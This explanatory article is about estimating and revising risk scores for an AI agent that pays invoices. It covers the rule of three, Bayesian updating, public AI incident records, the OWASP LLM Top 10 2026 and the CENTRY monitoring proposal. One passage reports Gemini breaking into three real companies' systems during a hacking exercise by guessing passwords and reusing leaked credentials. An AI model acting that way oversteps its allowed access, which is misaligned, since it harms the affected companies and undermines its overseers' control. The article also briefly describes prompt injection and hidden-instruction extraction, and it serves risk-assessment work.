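Suppose a score correctly estimates that, without a certain treatment, 100 patients each have a 40% risk of death and another 100 each have a 20% risk. Doctors treat only the first group, which halves its risk, so 20 patients die in each group. The score now seems to have overestimated the first group's risk by a factor of two, and its area under the curve is 0.5, no better than chance. If an analyst then "corrects" the first group's risk to 20%, doctors may stop treating such patients, and 40 of the next 100 will die.

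A risk model can appear inaccurate because people acted on its warnings and prevented the harm it predicted. Researchers call this the *treatment paradox*. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns that a patient with an infection is about to suffer a dangerous fall in blood pressure, which doctors then prevent with fluids and drugs. More effective treatment makes the warning appear less accurate. Similarly, an AI agent's incident record can make a high risk score look wrong if the score led the company to add checks that prevented incidents.

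The opposite error is also possible. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts a 0% chance for the next such patient. Its predictions match the outcomes perfectly, and nobody learns whether ECMO would have saved anyone. This error seems more dangerous than the first, which produces a poor test result that at least prompts someone to investigate.

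*Treatment use in prognostic model research* argues that a score that guides a treatment should estimate the risk without that treatment. That risk is hard to estimate from ordinary records. Analysts can add the treatment to the equation as another factor, but *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* notes that a doctor using the score doesn't yet know who will be treated. The sickest patients are also the most likely to get treatment, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look harmful. More elaborate methods estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment, but on ordinary records they work only if the analyst has measured everything that influenced both the doctor's decision to treat and the outcome.

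The most convincing test is a randomised trial, in which some hospitals or wards use the score, others don't, and researchers compare how many patients die in each group. Such a trial can show that a score saves lives even when its predictions look poor. But it is expensive and can take years, and by then the patients and treatments may have changed enough that the score needs recalibrating again.

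## Revising an AI agent's score as incidents arrive

The invoice company will have only a few incidents to learn from, unlike an intensive care unit. It expects about two lost payments a year, and it may have none for a while.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose the agent processes 300,000 invoices in three years without an unrecoverable payment. If losses occur independently at a rate of λ per invoice, the chance of seeing none in n invoices is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For 300,000 invoices, the bound is about one loss per 100,000 invoices.

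Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. It needs no prior, so it is useful to anyone who distrusts the company's panel. The two approaches nearly agree here. Updating the company's prior with the same incident-free record gives a mean of 0.5 per 100,000 and a 95% chance that the rate is below 1.2.

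*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how many patients were studied, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked. Thoroughness matters for invoices too. If the company notices only half of its losses, 300,000 invoices with no recorded loss provide only as much evidence as 150,000 would if it noticed every loss, and the upper bound doubles to 2 per 100,000.

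Drug companies have a related problem when a side effect first appears in reports from doctors and patients after a medicine goes on sale. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported, so regulatory guidance tells companies not to calculate a frequency from these reports. They instead use the rule of three: if none of 3,000 trial patients had the reaction, the upper bound on its frequency is 1 in 1,000. This bound can greatly overstate the frequency of a very rare reaction, but it is calculated from a known number of patients.

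The rule of three is little help with rare catastrophes. Suppose a single huge fraud could bankrupt the company, and the company will accept that happening once in 1,000 years. If the agent processes 100,000 invoices a year, that is one such fraud per 100 million invoices. To show with 95% confidence that the agent's rate is no higher, the company would need 300 million invoices without such a fraud, which would take 3,000 years.

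A thousand companies could process that many invoices in three years, but pooling their records assumes that they all run the same agent under the same conditions and that criminals don't change their methods. The invoices also wouldn't be independent, because one fault in a shared model could affect every company in the same week.

Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

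Testing safeguards separately takes far fewer trials. If a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail, and each passes all 30,000 of its tests, the rule of three bounds each failure rate at 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100 million. But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and testers can't establish that by testing each one on its own.

### Testing the prior before updating it

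The company should check that its prior is compatible with the record before combining the two. The statistician George Box recommended such a check in 1980, which uses the prior alone to calculate the chance of a record at least as extreme as the real one.

Suppose a different, more confident panel had produced a gamma prior with shape 4 and rate 20. Its mean is 0.2 losses per 100,000 invoices, and its middle 90% runs from 0.07 to 0.39. The agent then loses three payments in 300,000 invoices. To find how likely that was, an analyst averages the chance of each number of losses over all the rates in the prior. With p = 20/(20 + 3), or about 0.87, the results are:

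- No losses: p⁴ ≈ 57%
- One loss: 4 × (1 − p) × p⁴ ≈ 30%
- Two losses: 10 × (1 − p)² × p⁴ ≈ 10%
- Three or more: the remaining 3%

If the company updates this prior anyway, the estimate rises only from 0.2 to (4 + 3) / (20 + 3) ≈ 0.30 lost payments per 100,000 invoices, although the observed rate is 1.0. The prior carries as much weight as data from 2 million invoices, and the company would need 20 years of data to match it. The company's own, wider prior gave a 74% chance of three or more losses, so it does not conflict with the data.

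A 3% result is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the prior was wrong. A company that checked 30 sound priors this way would expect about one such result by chance. Three losses are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 2.9 per 100,000.

The investigation may find no problem with the prior. If one forger used the same trick three times, the losses are closer to one event than to three, and the calculation above exaggerates their conflict with the prior because it treats them as independent.

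It may also reveal a false assumption. For example, the experts may have believed that the bank holds payments to new accounts when it doesn't. The company should then discard their prior, because it describes a safer system than the one in use. The company could go back to a wider prior, such as its own, and update that to 1.25, or it could ask the experts for a new one. But the experts would now know about the three losses, so updating their new prior with those losses would count them twice.

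If nobody finds a cause, mixing the two priors is better than choosing one. Suppose that, before the agent started work, the company had given its confident prior a weight of 90% and its wider prior 10%. The chance of exactly three losses is 2.5% under the confident prior and 10.5% under the wider one, so Bayes' rule raises the wider prior's weight to 32%, and the combined estimate is 0.60. Had there been no losses, that weight would have fallen to about 1%. The company has to fix the starting weights in advance, because anyone who chooses them after seeing the losses can get almost any estimate between 0.30 and 1.25.

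### Missed losses, new versions and unknown exposure

Faults in the incident record can distort the updated estimate even when the prior is sound. The table shows how three common faults change the estimate, using the company's main prior (shape 2, rate 1) and three recorded losses.

| State of the record | Calculation | Losses per 100,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, 300,000 invoices | (2 + 3) / (1 + 3) | 1.25 |
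| Company detects half of its losses | (2 + 3) / (1 + 1.5) | 2.0 |
| Record from an old version, counted at half | (2 + 1.5) / (1 + 1.5) | 1.4 |
| Number of invoices unknown | None | No estimate |

If the company detects half of its losses, 300,000 invoices should produce as many recorded losses as 150,000 would with perfect detection. Halving the exposure corrects for this. The detection rate is usually uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, the estimate could range from 2.9 at 25% detection to 1.5 at 75%.

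Some losses are easier to miss than others. A supplier whose money went to a fraudster will complain about not being paid, but a supplier who was paid twice may keep quiet. The company could compare its payments with the statements of a random sample of suppliers to see how many errors its usual checks miss.

Recent losses will also be missing from the data, because the company counts a payment as lost only after 90 days and doesn't yet know the outcome of roughly the last 25,000 invoices. Leaving those invoices out of the exposure raises the estimate from 1.25 to 1.33. The correction is small after three years, but after six months it would remove half of the exposure.

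The old record may be less relevant to a new model version. If the company counts that record at half weight, it halves both the losses and the invoices. The estimate then moves back towards the prior's mean of 2, and its standard deviation grows from 0.56 to 0.75. The company has to choose the weight by judgment, because the data don't determine it. It might keep nearly the whole record if the vendor changed only the wording of the agent's reports, but very little if the vendor replaced the underlying model.

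Repeatedly discounting the old record limits how much the data can influence the score. Suppose a new version arrives every quarter, after 25,000 invoices, and the company halves the old record each time. The effective exposure is then at most 25,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 50,000 invoices, and the data never get more than a third of the weight. A company that wants its score to reflect experience may therefore prefer fewer, larger updates to the agent.

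The company cannot correct the estimate without an exposure count, which here is the number of invoices the agent has handled. Three losses would give an estimate of 2.5 if the agent had handled 100,000 invoices and 0.16 if it had handled 3 million. The company should log each invoice and the agent version that processed it from the first day, because it may not be able to reconstruct these figures later.

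### Near misses as extra evidence

The company can use near misses to improve its estimate as well as to test its scenario model. Suppose two agents have each processed 300,000 invoices without a loss, but staff stopped 60 fraudulent payments by the first agent and only 3 by the second. Their loss records are identical, but the first agent relies much more on staff to prevent losses.

To compare the two, the company needs to estimate the share of fraudulent payments that staff miss. Suppose its prior for that share carries as much weight as observing ten fraudulent payments, of which staff missed two.

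- First agent: it accepts 20 fraudulent invoices per 100,000, and staff miss an estimated 2 / (10 + 60) ≈ 2.9% of them, which gives 0.57 losses per 100,000.
- Second agent: it accepts 1 per 100,000, and staff miss an estimated 2 / (10 + 3) ≈ 15%, which gives 0.15.

The first agent's estimate is nearly four times as high. That agent would also lose far more payments if the company later cut the staff check to save money.

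The calculation assumes that the payments that staff stopped resemble the ones they would miss. They may not, because staff probably catch crude forgeries and miss skilled ones. The company should record how each near miss came to light and how convincing the forgery was.

Near-miss counts also depend on how willing people are to report them. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and it warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how common a problem is. If the invoice company starts praising staff for reporting near misses, the count may double even if the agent hasn't changed. Automatic logs of stopped payments avoid this problem.

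### Public records of AI incidents

One company's incident record grows slowly, so it helps to look at incidents elsewhere. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects incidents mostly from news reports. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, has 7,725 entries. It mixes real cases with research demonstrations and labels each entry as curated, reviewed or automatic, so users can leave out the less reliable ones. These collections can't be used to calculate an incident rate, but they can help the company find failures that its experts didn't think of, such as one with no branch in the scenario model.

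Incidents can also take months to become public. According to PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise in May 2026. It guessed passwords and reused credentials from public code repositories before it stopped. Google disclosed this only after journalists asked, and the tracker's entry dates from 19 September, so a count made that summer would not have included it.

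Insurers handle such reporting delays by estimating how many losses have happened but not yet been reported, based on how long earlier claims took to arrive. That method needs a history of similar delays, and it works badly when the date of disclosure depends on whether a journalist asks about the incident.

Some laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the authorities without undue delay. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that takes months to notice an incident can therefore still meet the Californian deadline.

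These laws will hardly help the invoice company because they are aimed at model developers and severe harms. A $40,000 payment to the wrong supplier would normally be far below their thresholds. They also don't require developers to publish how many tasks their models perform, so even a complete list of reports wouldn't be enough to calculate an incident rate.

American rules for automated cars have the same gap. Since 2021, the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes, but it publishes the reports without the miles driven, so a company with many crashes may just have more cars on the road.

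Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, lists on its safety website the miles its cars have driven without a human driver and the crashes they were in, so outsiders can calculate crashes per million miles and compare them with human driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, made this comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

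The police never learn of many human crashes, so without a correction for under-reporting, the comparison would have made human drivers look safer than they are. The regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the true number is about 1 / 0.68 = 1.47 times the recorded one.

Even this record was too short to estimate the rate of deaths, the rarest outcome. If Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without any deaths, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The miles also came from several versions of the software, so Waymo also has to decide how much old data should count.

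An agent vendor could publish the same kind of table, listing tasks completed, incidents by severity and the software version. Customers could then start from a base rate, but they would still have to adjust it for their own invoices and checks.

### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), dated 3 August, uses incident records in ranking the security risks of applications built on large language models (LLMs). Earlier editions ranked these risks entirely by a vote of practitioners. The list is separate from AIVSS and from OWASP's list for agents.

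Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that his team gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Using automatic classifiers, the team found that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort into categories. The vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the same figures, while the OWASP GenAI Security Project's press release (2026) mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents".

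| 2026 | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | The model follows instructions hidden in something it reads | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches someone who shouldn't have it | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or add-on from outside is unsafe | 3 |
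| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with data the model learns from or retrieves | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up huge costs or overload the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or programs act on a convincing wrong answer | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract the model's hidden instructions or settings | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the search that selects documents for the model | 8 |
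| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in the vote and the incident record, and both were evidence for moving excessive agency up. The largest gap was for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, yet rose only two places. Invicti suggests that practitioners still think of misinformation as a user believing a chatbot's wrong answer, when such an answer can now trigger an action in another program.

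Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP thinks security teams defend against these attacks so heavily that few clean examples reach public databases, and that the incident count therefore understates the risk.

This explanation, known in medicine as the treatment paradox, is plausible. But one could use the same argument to defend a high expert ranking for any risk that rarely appears in the records. Misclassification is another possible explanation. If hidden instructions make an agent leak customer data, for example, the public report may describe only the leak, and a classifier would put it under information disclosure. OWASP could test its explanation by comparing well-defended applications with poorly defended ones,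 or by counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones, as EPSS does for software flaws.

The incident count has its own weaknesses. An entry in a vulnerability database usually describes a flaw that someone found, which may never have harmed anyone. The databases also don't record how widely a feature is used, so a risk can rise in the ranking just because more companies use the affected feature.

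Prompt injection must have stayed first because of something besides its positions in the two orders, such as how far ahead it was in the vote. With three-quarters of the weight on first place and a quarter on eleventh or lower, its average position is 3.5 at best. If sensitive information disclosure was second in both orders, it would average 2 and overtake prompt injection.

After each revision, users of the list also need to check the labels in their old records. Respan (2026) notes that LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption, so a company that recorded a finding as "LLM06" without the year may later fix the wrong problem. The same risk applies to any agent score whose categories change.

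### A fixed weight or a growing one

According to ReversingLabs, OWASP's leaders limited incident data to a quarter of the weight because one noisy year could wrongly override practitioners' collective judgment. That weight is enough to move a risk by a tier when votes and incidents differ widely.

That caution suits a first attempt, but a fixed weight stays the same even as more records reduce the noise. Insurers use a credibility formula that gives the data more weight as exposure grows. The table shows the results of both rules for the invoice agent, starting from the prior mean of 2 losses per 100,000.

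| Record | Observed rate | Estimate with a fixed 25% | Estimate with a growing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 invoices, 1 loss | 10 | 4.0 | 2.7 (weight 9%) |
| 300,000 invoices, 3 losses | 1 | 1.75 | 1.25 (weight 75%) |
| 10 million invoices, 100 losses | 1 | 1.75 | 1.01 (weight 99%) |

The fixed weight gives too much influence to the single early loss. It then stays at 1.75 no matter how long the agent performs better than expected. The two rules give the data equal weight only at about 33,000 invoices, or four months of use.

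Raising the weight on incident records over time has a drawback too, because more records don't remove a bias. If half of all losses go undetected, ten million invoices will give a very precise estimate of the wrong rate. OWASP's argument about noise is therefore a reason to start with a low weight and raise it each year, but heavy defence, if it really hides prompt injection from the record, is a reason never to trust the count fully.

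The company can allow for both by adding the uncertainty about bias to the formula. Its prior has a variance of 2, and the random variance in the observed rate is 2/E, where E is the exposure in units of 100,000 invoices. If B is the variance due to possible bias in the record, the weight is:

Z = 2 / (2 + 2/E + B)

With B = 0, the weight after 300,000 invoices is 75%, as before. If the company thinks the recorded rate might be off by about 1 per 100,000 even with unlimited data, then B = 1, the weight after 300,000 invoices is 55%, and it can never exceed 67%. Capping the weight at 25% would require B = 6, a typical error of about 2.4 per 100,000, which is larger than the prior estimate itself. A company that doubts its records that much should fix them before adjusting the weight.

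OWASP ranks categories instead of estimating a rate, so it can't use these numbers directly. It could still announce in advance how it will give incidents more weight as the records grow and improve, as the nuclear insurers did for claims.

### CENTRY, a proposal for continual updating

The invoice company might revise its estimate every few months. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that would revise an AI's risk ratings after every interaction and restrict the AI when the ratings get too high.

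CENTRY assigns risk to an AI system's data, hardware and model. Before deployment, experts set a prior for each. Documentation about where a dataset came from, for example, would inform the data prior. Banerjee and Raju compare setting these priors to film classification, in which a board rates a film's content before anyone knows how a particular audience will react.

Once the AI is running, CENTRY repeats a cycle:

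1. **Predict.** It calculates which inputs and actions are likely next.
2. **Surprise.** It compares the prediction with what happened. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the event, so an event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 scores about 6.9.
3. **Explain.** It updates its beliefs about the three parts and turns them into risk ratings from 0 to 1. If a rating exceeds its limit, CENTRY can act, for instance by cutting off a dataset, limiting computing power or requiring a person's approval.
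4. **Learn.** It adjusts its own model and its rules for intervening.

CENTRY tracks fast changes in behaviour separately from slow changes in risk, so one odd day need not change the long-term ratings much. The model also includes CENTRY's own interventions, which could reduce the treatment paradox because a quiet month after a restriction need not count as evidence that the unrestricted AI is safe.

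Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that surprise alone is a poor measure of danger. CENTRY might register high surprise when the invoice agent handles a new but honest supplier, but when the agent pays a good forgery, the payment looks like thousands of others. CENTRY monitors what the agent does but doesn't directly observe the harm, so someone still has to find out which payments were lost.

CENTRY can learn to connect behaviour with its causes from a database of past cases, each supported by evidence such as an audit or an incident investigation. New cases stay provisional until later evidence supports both the risk and its cause. This is sensible because a system that trained on its own guesses could become steadily more confident in a mistake.

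Banerjee and Raju prove that CENTRY can keep all three risks within their limits with a chosen probability, but only under demanding conditions. CENTRY has to estimate the probability that each risk will exceed its limit at each future step, and someone has to know the most by which those estimates could be too low. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of any breach over the next ten steps and divides it evenly among the 3 × 10 = 30 combinations of risk and step. For each combination, the estimated probability plus the allowance for its error can't exceed about 0.17%.

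By the rule of three, it would take about 1,800 comparable cases without a breach to show that just one of these probabilities is below 0.17%. Checking whether a breach occurred is also hard, because nobody can directly observe how much of the risk comes from the data, the hardware or the model. The proof shows what good calibration would achieve, but the company would still have to establish that CENTRY is well calibrated. The guarantee doesn't apply if no available restriction keeps the estimates low enough.

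The three parts also fit the invoice agent poorly because its losses depend heavily on how many forgeries arrive, whether staff catch them and what the bank allows. Banerjee and Raju say users can add parts for human oversight, outside tools and the setting the AI works in, but each addition needs its own prior, limit and evidence.

Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in AI risk modelling will depend partly on institutions that can maintain and update the models. At a company with two or three losses a year, one person could do this by keeping the invoice count, investigating each loss and rerunning the gamma update every quarter. CENTRY would better suit an operator with millions of interactions a day and a reliable way of learning which ones caused harm.
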